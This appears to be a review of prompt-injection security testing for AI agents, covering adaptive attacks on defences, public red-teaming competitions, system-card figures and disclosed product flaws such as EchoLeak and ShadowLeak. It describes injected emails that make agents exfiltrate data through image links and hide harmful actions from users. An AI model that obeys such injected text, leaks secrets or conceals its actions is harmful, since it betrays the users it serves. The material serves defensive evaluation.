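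The filter would be less useful for the email assistant. A company can list its passwords but not every sentence that would disclose the terms of a draft contract, and a message with false bank details need not contain a secret. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells the kind of testing the paper recommends.

### Rules outside the model

Defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model have had much less adaptive testing. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues examined one of them, Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permitted actions. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the list and can extend it as the agent works. The researchers attacked that model with an injection that disguised the malicious action as a harmless, already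 approved step.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent using a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, and three groups of AgentDojo tasks. On average, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The attack designed for Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They suggest that disguising the instruction made it less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers designed their attack with knowledge of the defence, but they wrote a single template by hand and never revised it in response to failures. In one of the three groups, no attack worked even without a defence, so that group adds nothing to the comparison. The researchers also didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, which is the most natural way to get past a list of permissions. With Progent, the agent completed about 26% of its tasks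 under attack, compared with 45% without it, and needed roughly 15 times as many model calls. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, is building its own security tools on the same principle.

Progent's developers had earlier run their own adaptive attacks with a stronger model and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. The two sets of results agree, and a fixed rule should be harder to defeat than a classifier because no wording can change what the rule permits. Nobody has yet tested these designs with a search as large as the one Nasr and colleagues used.

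### Pop-ups that hide where they lead

Some agents operate websites by looking at screenshots, so an attacker can also mislead them through what a page displays. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built test pages with pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again. The harmful destination is in the page's code and doesn't appear in the screenshot. An attack succeeded if the agent typed something into a false sign-in page, granted a permission or requested a file. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had at most ten rounds to revise a pop-up.

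In November they reported average success rates of about 92% across 10 defences for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements. Most of that had little to do with adapting. The fixed pages already succeeded about 90% of the time without a defence, and most defences barely changed the figure. Adapting made a large difference in four cases:

| Defence | What the agent receives | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
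|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshot and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |

SnapGuard did well on the fixed pages partly by luck. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of image complexity, which the plain borders of the test pages triggered. When the attacker could change the background, most of the protection disappeared.

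Several of the defences had stopped nearly every attack in an older set of fixed pages, where the pop-ups openly stated the malicious request. Those results did not hold on a new set of fixed pages built on a different idea, even without an adaptive attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their own pages. The attack rate on those pages fell from around 90% to zero, but the detector raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Readers can miss this kind of failure when a report gives the attack rate without the false-alarm rate.

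### When more attacks give a weaker defence

Developers often harden a model by running an automated attacker against it, collecting the attacks that work and training the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He and colleagues, November 2026) tested the intuitive assumption that a better attacker, which finds more working attacks, produces a stronger model.

He and colleagues compared two attack tools based on reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, the second of which Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and yielded 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and yielded 4,282. He and colleagues trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, then tested both copies on 40 new tasks using three attack methods that were not used in training. Under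 the most effective of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 47.5% of the tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 27.5%.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method, in which the model imitates examples of correct behaviour. They also built their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward for a working attack that uses a strategy it hasn't found before. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the attacker won under the worst method.

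| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only one of the gaps is large, at eight tasks out of 40. Even a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in twenty if two equally good defences faced separate sets of 40 tasks. The Llama-8B results can hardly show an effect of size, because the two collections were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks). The team had also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The results support the conclusion that a larger collection doesn't reliably give a stronger defence, but they don't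 establish that it gives a weaker one.

He and colleagues attribute this to the tools repeating themselves. A tool that finds one working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, can earn its reward by using it again. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety feature by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. The model then trains on thousands of rewordings of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to others.

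To check this, the researchers had a language model describe each attack's strategy and measured how well the strategies collected so far could explain attacks from an unseen set. The measure stopped rising early in the run for both older tools but kept rising for PIPETTE-Red. The table also fits the explanation, since PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the strongest defence in every row. Its collections were also the largest, which suggests that a large collection does no harm when its variety grows with its size. But the researchers trained PIPETTE-Red to do well on this measure, and nobody outside the team has repeated the experiment.

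The lesson for buyers holds even if the experiment is too small to prove it. A supplier who says that its agent was trained or tested on thousands of successful attacks has only counted messages. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) suggests that buyers should ask how many of those attacks were really different.

### Are attackers with large budgets realistic?

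Defenders can object that laboratory attackers have unfair advantages. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. A stranger who emails the assistant can't see its tool calls or a filter's confidence score, and might be noticed after the first hundred strange messages.

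The recorded budgets were not large, though. When Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate how many queries the hardest targets require. Zhang and colleagues' attacker had ten rounds. The five defences that collapsed in the chatbot test did so after roughly 400 to 2,800 messages. The email assistant's threat model allows the outside sender a budget large enough for any of these attacks.

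The skill needed to attack these defences is also becoming easier to obtain. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that ordinary AI coding assistants could read the code of three defences, work out their hidden assumptions and write attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

The objection about feedback is stronger, because an attacker who needs hundreds of tries against the company's live system could be noticed on any of them. But the attacker can buy the same product and practise in private, and some attacks developed on one model also work on others. Zhang and colleagues tested pop-ups optimised against one model, unchanged, on agents running two other models behind the same defences. The pop-ups succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average. A company that relies on catching the attacker early therefore needs evidence that its monitoring works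 and that practice elsewhere wouldn't help, and a static test provides neither.

Laboratory attackers can also be too weak. In *PIPETTE*, a search run by a small model with 4 billion parameters beat MetaSecAlign on 12.5% of tasks. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks against a larger version of the same defence and reached a 96% success rate. The targets and tasks differed, so the attacker's strength may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about the attack success rate of 10% or less that *PIPETTE* reports for its own defence. The attackers in that test were also not told how PIPETTE works, and knowing the design had raised the success rate against MELON by 19 percentage points.

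A tester can avoid much of this argument by reporting the success rate after different numbers of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues quote such figures, which Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. It rose more slowly, presumably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. With several figures instead of a single percentage, a company can estimate the success rate for the number of attempts its own threat model allows.

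### What a low rate on a fixed benchmark is worth

A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is not strong evidence that a defence works, because a weak defence can easily produce the same result. Nasr and colleagues found that the static test had a 0% attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini with every defence and with none, while the search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. The static results therefore could not distinguish a good defence from a poor one or from none. Developers also tend to know the public benchmarks while they design their defences, which makes a low rate even easier to achieve.

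A high attack success rate on a static test is much more informative than a low one. Static attacks got past Spotlighting 28% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is enough to reject the defence without trying an adaptive attack. Static tests are also easy to repeat, so a company can run one after every update to check whether a filter has stopped working. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some value against unsophisticated attackers, and a static test gives a rough idea of how well a filter stops people who copy published attacks. That estimate soon goes out of date because attacks change, as they did when pop-ups went from openly malicious to innocent-looking.

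If a supplier tells the company that injections succeed against its assistant 1% of the time on AgentDojo, the company learns that the defence is switched on and recognises known attacks, but almost nothing about whether an outside sender could get the draft contract. To find that out, it needs an adaptive test on the assistant as installed, with a record of the attackers' knowledge, number of attempts and variety of methods, and of the share of ordinary work the assistant still completes. A low success rate in that test would still show only that these attackers failed, but it would be better evidence than the AgentDojo result because they were trying to beat this particular defence.

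## Tests by outsiders: public competitions and government institutes

Few companies can recruit enough skilled attackers to run a serious adaptive test. Public competitions recruit them by paying outsiders for attacks that work. Government institutes employ their own experts, and developers sometimes let these institutes examine a model before its release. Both produce much better evidence than testing against a fixed list of attacks, though people easily misread the resulting percentages.

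### A competition for attacks that users would not notice

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers helped design the 41 scenarios. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

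Each scenario starts partway through a conversation in which a user has given an agent an ordinary task. The participant writes one piece of what the agent reads next, such as an email, a code file or part of a web page. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the participant writes the text of a marketing email. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so that the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

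An attack generally had to pass two checks to count. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then read the agent's final reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including whether it concealed the attack. Every score had to exceed 7. Dziemian and colleagues added the second check because users tend to read only the final reply, although many products also keep a long log of the agent's actions. Two scenarios used only the language model, and seven used only the program, so an attack in those seven could count even if the reply revealed it.

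Participants successfully attacked every model, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools such as email or shopping systems were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents that operated a screen and 2.51% for coding agents.

These rates count only attempts in which the agent also concealed the harmful action, so they are lower than the rates at which agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and concealed it in roughly a quarter of those. The company with the email assistant should care about the 2%, because a draft contract sent to an outsider has leaked whether or not the assistant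 conceals sending it.

### Attacks on the toughest models work on the others

The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 was vulnerable to 2.5% of them, and the weakest model, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, to 53%. These rates are higher than in the competition because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model.

Attacks transferred more readily from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 replayed attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker with the resources to practise on the most resistant model therefore ends up with attacks that are useful against nearly every model. A tester who replays attacks from a weak model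 on a strong one will get a misleadingly low success rate.

Some attacks also needed little adapting. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues think this reflects weaknesses in how developers generally train models to follow instructions, and they recommend defences that limit what an agent can do.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models did slightly better, but this could easily arise by chance among 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Anthropic's models did follow the expected order, with rates of 0.5% for the largest,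 1.0% for the middle one and 1.3% for the smallest. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of ability.

### What the participants knew and what they lacked

The participants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take, down to the details of the tool call. A real attacker would usually have to discover or guess this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real-world attacks.

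Calling these rates an "upper bound" seems too strong. They are averages over all participants, including beginners, and a small number of skilled people produced a large share of the successes. A skilled attacker with the same information could do better than the average. The competition also gave attackers only one turn, so they could not see how the agent reacted and then escalate within the same conversation.

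Other test conditions could have raised or lowered the rates. The organisers asked suppliers to switch off the filters that normally surround their models, so the results describe the models and not finished products. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. The researchers compared the two settings for only one model, Kimi K2, and 30% of the replayed attacks succeeded against it with reasoning and 35% without. Each attack was judged on a single run, although the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

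The competition was also not fully independent of its sponsors. Anthropic proposed it and advised on its design, and staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are among the paper's authors. Participants saw the models under random names, so probably no one could have steered attacks away from a sponsor's model, but the sponsors did have a say in what was tested.

### A larger competition in spring 2025

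*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, bigger contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants broke every model in every scenario. They could attack as the user or hide instructions in material that the agent read. Hidden instructions had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks made as the user.

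Those two figures, and the overall average of 12.7%, count successes per user session. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%. Gray Swan reported a range of 1.47% to 6.49% for the individual models. The later competition's success rate also depends on the denominator, because participants could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts, so the overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Comparing the 12.7% from the spring with the 3.2% from the later competition would show an apparent fourfold improvement, but only because the denominators differ.

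Even with matching denominators, comparing the two competitions wouldn't measure progress, because they used different models and scenarios, and the spring one had no general rule about concealment and allowed direct attacks. A more suggestive difference is that participants in the later competition broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, whereas every model in the spring competition was broken in every scenario. But the spring models each faced about four times as many attempts, so participants might have broken Claude Opus 4.5 in more scenarios if they had made as many.

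### What a rate means after many attempts

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the number of attempts that gives an even chance of at least one success is:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

A 50% chance of at least one success takes about 139 attempts for *p* = 0.5% and about 8 for *p* = 8.5%. A 95% chance takes about 598 attempts at the lower rate and 34 at the higher. The company's threat model allows the outside sender a few thousand messages, so by this formula even the best model in the competition would almost certainly fail at least once.

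The formula is wrong for real attacks because scenarios differ a great deal in difficulty, so attempts are not independent. Suppose a model can't be broken in half of its scenarios and fails on 1% of attempts in the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.5%, but after 139 attempts at a scenario picked at random, the chance of a break is about 38%, and further attempts can't raise it above 50%.

Something like this happened with Claude Opus 4.5, which faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 for each. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, about seven scenarios (20%) would have had no successful attack. The actual number was 24. The uneven spread of attempts may account for some of the difference, but hardly all of it. The company would therefore learn more from the success rate for the one scenario it fears than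 from the average.

Attackers succeed more often once they have found a message that works. The 0.5% success rate comes from attempts made while people were still searching for one. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had already broken the Claude and GPT models, those attacks worked again on the same models at least half the time. Someone who has found or bought a working message can therefore expect a success rate closer to 50% than to 0.5%. Successes against several of the other models also rose more steeply at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

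A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks, for the same reason. Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. If all attempts were alike, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but that limit doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method. Willison still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

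### Later rounds and replayed attacks

Gray Swan has continued the competition, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The clearest figures from these rounds come from system cards, in which developers report how they tested a model. Gray Swan selects attacks from these rounds that transferred well between models and replays them on new models.

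In its July 2026 card, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts would break Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for Opus 5, but Gray Swan had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and some requests in the new tests passed to an older model. A buyer who compared one model's July figure with another's September figure could easily pick the wrong model.

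The table compares some published rates with the rates expected under independence. The GPT-5.6 Sol row comes from the July version of the benchmark and the others from the September version.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
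| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The gaps for the Claude models are small enough that rounding could explain part of them. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is large, probably because its failures were concentrated in a few scenarios.

These rates are very low for the Claude models. In September the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts. But a replay is a static test, even if skilled people wrote the attacks. Anthropic also reports only on models that were not targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it means that nobody designed these attacks to beat the models in the table, as an attacker targeting a particular product would.

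### Two tests in the same system card

The September card also includes a test that more closely resembles an attack by a determined attacker. Shade, an automated attack tool built by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained it on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new models. The "probes" in the table are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. All four models used extended reasoning.

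| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had the best result of any model on the replayed attacks, which had a 0.3% success rate against it in coding scenarios after 15 attempts. Against Shade, it did far worse than Sonnet 5, and 9.26% of single attempts succeeded. Both results are in the same document, and a supplier could truthfully quote either without mentioning the other.

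Shade had a considerable advantage because it had practised on the test scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. The probes cut Fable 5.1's rate by more than three-quarters, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked fell only from 31 to 18 out of 40. The second measure is more useful for deciding whether a patient attacker could get in.

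This test also shows that the independence formula can be badly wrong. If each attempt independently had a 9.26% chance of success, a scenario would have less than a one in 100 million chance of surviving 200 attempts, yet nine of Fable 5.1's 40 scenarios survived.

Reflection AI's results for its first model, Beam, show the same contrast between a developer's own fixed test and an outsider's search. The company planted one standard message in material the agent read, and the attack worked in 3.1% of episodes on one benchmark and 3.6% on another. After the company added a short written policy against following such instructions, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. Reflection AI says that these results cover one fixed attack. It also commissioned Gray Swan to run Shade on Beam in 85 agent scenarios, with up to 200 attempts in each. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the search could still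 find a working attack in most scenarios.

System cards go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, about two months after the card containing these figures was published.

### Tests by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has put much of its effort into jailbreaks. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of harmful requests. By the end of 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested, but the time they needed had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase.

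The rise in expert time is probably the more useful of the two findings. One success proves that a safeguard can be beaten, so the finding that every system can be broken would remain true even if each break took a year. The rise from minutes to hours means that casual misuse has become harder, though a small team of specialists can still get through in a working day. The time may not keep rising, and it may not have risen for every developer. Expert hours also become a less consistent measure of difficulty as AI systems become able to do more of the experts' work.

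Developers' claims about the same safeguards tend to be less exact. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which agrees with the institute's general picture but gives buyers no figure for the hours required. The institute ran its network tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, so they show what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards but not how hard that would be.

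The US centre has concentrated more on hijacking, its name for indirect prompt injection. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and its new name is the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In 2025, the centre tested agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In simulated environments, the agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those built on leading US models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* repeated in 2026 that DeepSeek's models remained more vulnerable.

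The centre has a stake in its finding, since its duties, according to NIST, include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. Still, the public competition partly supports the finding, because participants broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario on which they could test it. They did the same to Gemini 2.5 Pro, an American model, which had the highest attack success rate of all 13 models, so country of origin was a poor guide to a model's security in that competition.

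DeepSeek has since released new models. In Reflection AI's fixed test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed none of the injections on either benchmark, while the earlier V4 Flash had followed 17.9% on one and 10.0% on the other. This rules out the crudest weakness in the newer model, but the test used only one fixed message, so it can't show whether the gap that the US centre found has closed.

### What each tester can see

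Competition participants see the agent's replies but not the model's internals or the company's other defences. Developers can see nearly everything about their own models, and can run a test with each safeguard on and off, as Anthropic did with its probes, to find out which one is stopping attacks. They know much less about other developers' models. After the competition of late 2025, each developer received the attacks on its own models and on models with public parameters, while only the UK and US institutes received the full set. The institutes are therefore better placed than any single company to notice an attack that works across the industry.

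The access outsiders are given also affects which system they test. In that competition, Gray Swan had suppliers turn their filters off. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, citing the growing abilities of its models. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs on the replayed attacks and in about half of its coding runs, so the outside test of Fable 5.1 was partly a test of Opus 4.8. It made little difference this time, as attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs handled by Opus 4.8 and four of 5,471 handled by Fable 5.1. The arrangement resembles what customers get, but outsiders can't tell whether the new model is robust without its classifiers and have to rely on the developer for that.

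Developers also choose what to publish. VentureBeat reported that the testing company Promptfoo found jailbreak success against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rising from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could use several turns, and that OpenAI's card for the model had no comparable figure. Outside testers also make mistakes. For example, Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier tests of Claude models had used extended reasoning despite being labelled as running without it. Anthropic had already published those results in previous cards.

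Most people outside this circle can check very little. Gray Swan released the software for its late-2025 competition but withheld nearly all the successful attacks to avoid helping real attackers. It published 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they had not worked on any of the closed models. A company that replayed them against an assistant built on one of those models should expect a success rate near zero and would learn almost nothing from it. For a useful test, it would have to find its own attackers or ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark.

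Neither option would test the assistant as installed, with its mailbox, permissions and filters. Gray Swan has begun a three-week public bounty, sponsored by Reflection AI and other developers, that tests agents as customers use them. It should show how much the surrounding software adds to the model's own resistance, at least for products whose makers have agreed to enter them.

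## Flaws that researchers found and reported in products

Researchers also attack finished products on their own initiative, leaving in place the filters and permissions that customers have. When an attack works, they usually report it to the maker and publish an account after the maker fixes the flaw. These accounts can't show how often products fail, because researchers choose well-known targets and rarely write up failed attempts. But the accounts often give enough detail to work out which test the maker left out.

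### EchoLeak: one email against four safeguards

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mail and files that the employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through this search by sending a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

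The attack began when the employee asked Copilot a question for which its search picked out the attacker's email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. To make Copilot more likely to pick it out, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many ordinary office topics and repeated the hidden instructions in each. The instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive information in its prompt into the web address of a picture, and the employee's browser sent that information out when it fetched the picture.

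Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind and had built several safeguards against them, but each depended on an assumption that turned out to be false. The last column of the table lists a suggested test for each safeguard that would have exposed the gap.

| Safeguard | Assumption | How the email got past it | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that looks for injected instructions | Malicious text looks like a command to an AI | It addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI | Attacks written as office mail and revised until one passes |
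| Filter that removes outside links and pictures from answers | The filter recognises every way of writing a link | It used a notation that the filter missed | Every notation that the display software accepts |
| List of sites from which the browser may load pictures | Listed sites don't pass requests on to other sites | It used a Microsoft Teams address that fetches pages from anywhere | A search of each listed site for such a service |
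| References to the sources of an answer | Copilot names the emails it used | It asked the "recipient" not to mention the email | Injected text that tries to suppress its own source |

Microsoft could have tested the whole chain in a single end-to-end test by putting a fake secret in a test account, sending malicious emails from outside and checking whether any outgoing request contained the secret.

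Nobody has documented harm to a customer. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports Microsoft's statement that it fixed the flaw before it affected customers. The flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, lists its exploitation status as "none" (GCVE, 2025). Customers could hardly have checked this themselves, because a successful attack would have shown them a broken image at most. Microsoft was better placed to check, because the data would have left through its Teams service.

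Aim's researchers studied Copilot for about three months, somewhat longer than the "some weeks" in the email assistant's threat model. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft needed five months to repair the flaw, partly because it took time to involve the right teams. A first fix in April was incomplete, and Aim held back its findings until June.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, propose keeping outside email out of answers about internal projects, and argue that the attack would then fail by design. But their table of mitigations lists a very similar measure as failing to stop the leak. They worked only from public information and did not test either claim experimentally.

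Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attacker needed a picture to get the data out. The hypothetical company's email assistant can send messages, so an attacker who got past its classifier could have it email the draft contract. The safeguards on links and pictures would not prevent this.

### The same kind of leak, before and after

EchoLeak was less novel than its publicity suggested. In a post with the same title as Ravia's, Willison described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products", including Copilot itself. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a flaw discovered in February 2024 let an email make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, so its testers could have derived the version with a picture from it.

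In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that when it receives a report, it repairs the specific flaw and looks for variants. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes another leak from Copilot, which the security company Varonis published less than a year later. The victim clicked on a genuine Microsoft link whose address contained extra text, and Copilot's search page treated the text as instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put the result into the address of a picture. A safeguard made such pictures harmless only after Copilot had finished writing its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the picture.

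As in EchoLeak, the browser would load images only from permitted sites, and the attacker found a permitted Microsoft service that fetches other addresses, in this case Bing's image search. Bing was on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025, so checking every site on it could have revealed the problem a year earlier. Varonis had used the same entry point against the consumer version of Copilot, and its researchers were surprised that it worked on the business version.

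SearchLeak shows that Microsoft's search for variants was incomplete. It doesn't show that Microsoft failed to look, because the company may have fixed many others that outsiders never heard about. A tester who inspected only Copilot's finished answers would have missed the flaw, because the test had to record network traffic while Copilot was still writing.

Restrictions on the user's browser don't prevent data theft when the agent itself can visit websites. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research, an agent that could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The attack used hidden text in an email to make the agent find private data and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have seen it. OpenAI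 received a report of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August.

### Coding agents, a browser assistant and a tool server

Many software teams let an AI agent review code on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss their programs. On public projects, strangers can propose changes and leave comments. In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed that a stranger's text could hijack such agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack worked on products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

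An attacker could put malicious text in the title of a proposed change, a bug report or a comment. The text made the agents leak access keys, which the attacker could use to act with the agent's permissions. The design relied on the model to treat a stranger's comment only as material to review, even though the same agent could access the keys. A tester could have exposed this flaw by giving the agent a fake key, commenting from an account with no special rights and checking whether the key appeared anywhere public. The most reliable fix would be to keep keys away from any agent that reads strangers' text.

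Users of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could pin a plugin, that is, fix it to one version they trusted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that the plugin's owner could still replace it with malicious code, without using prompt injection. To find this flaw, a test only needed to swap a pinned plugin and check whether the agent detected the change.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant that can read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a click was real. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click with six lines of code and start one of these tasks. The flaw was ordinary, but what the assistant was allowed to do made it serious. Manifold rated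 it as high severity, and as critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking.

In this case the model behaved as expected, because the request looked legitimate. Testing it against hostile emails would not have found the flaw. Browsers mark clicks that come from a program, so an ordinary code review could have spotted the missing check for that mark. The threat model also had to include other extensions, which a team worried only about malicious web pages might have left out.

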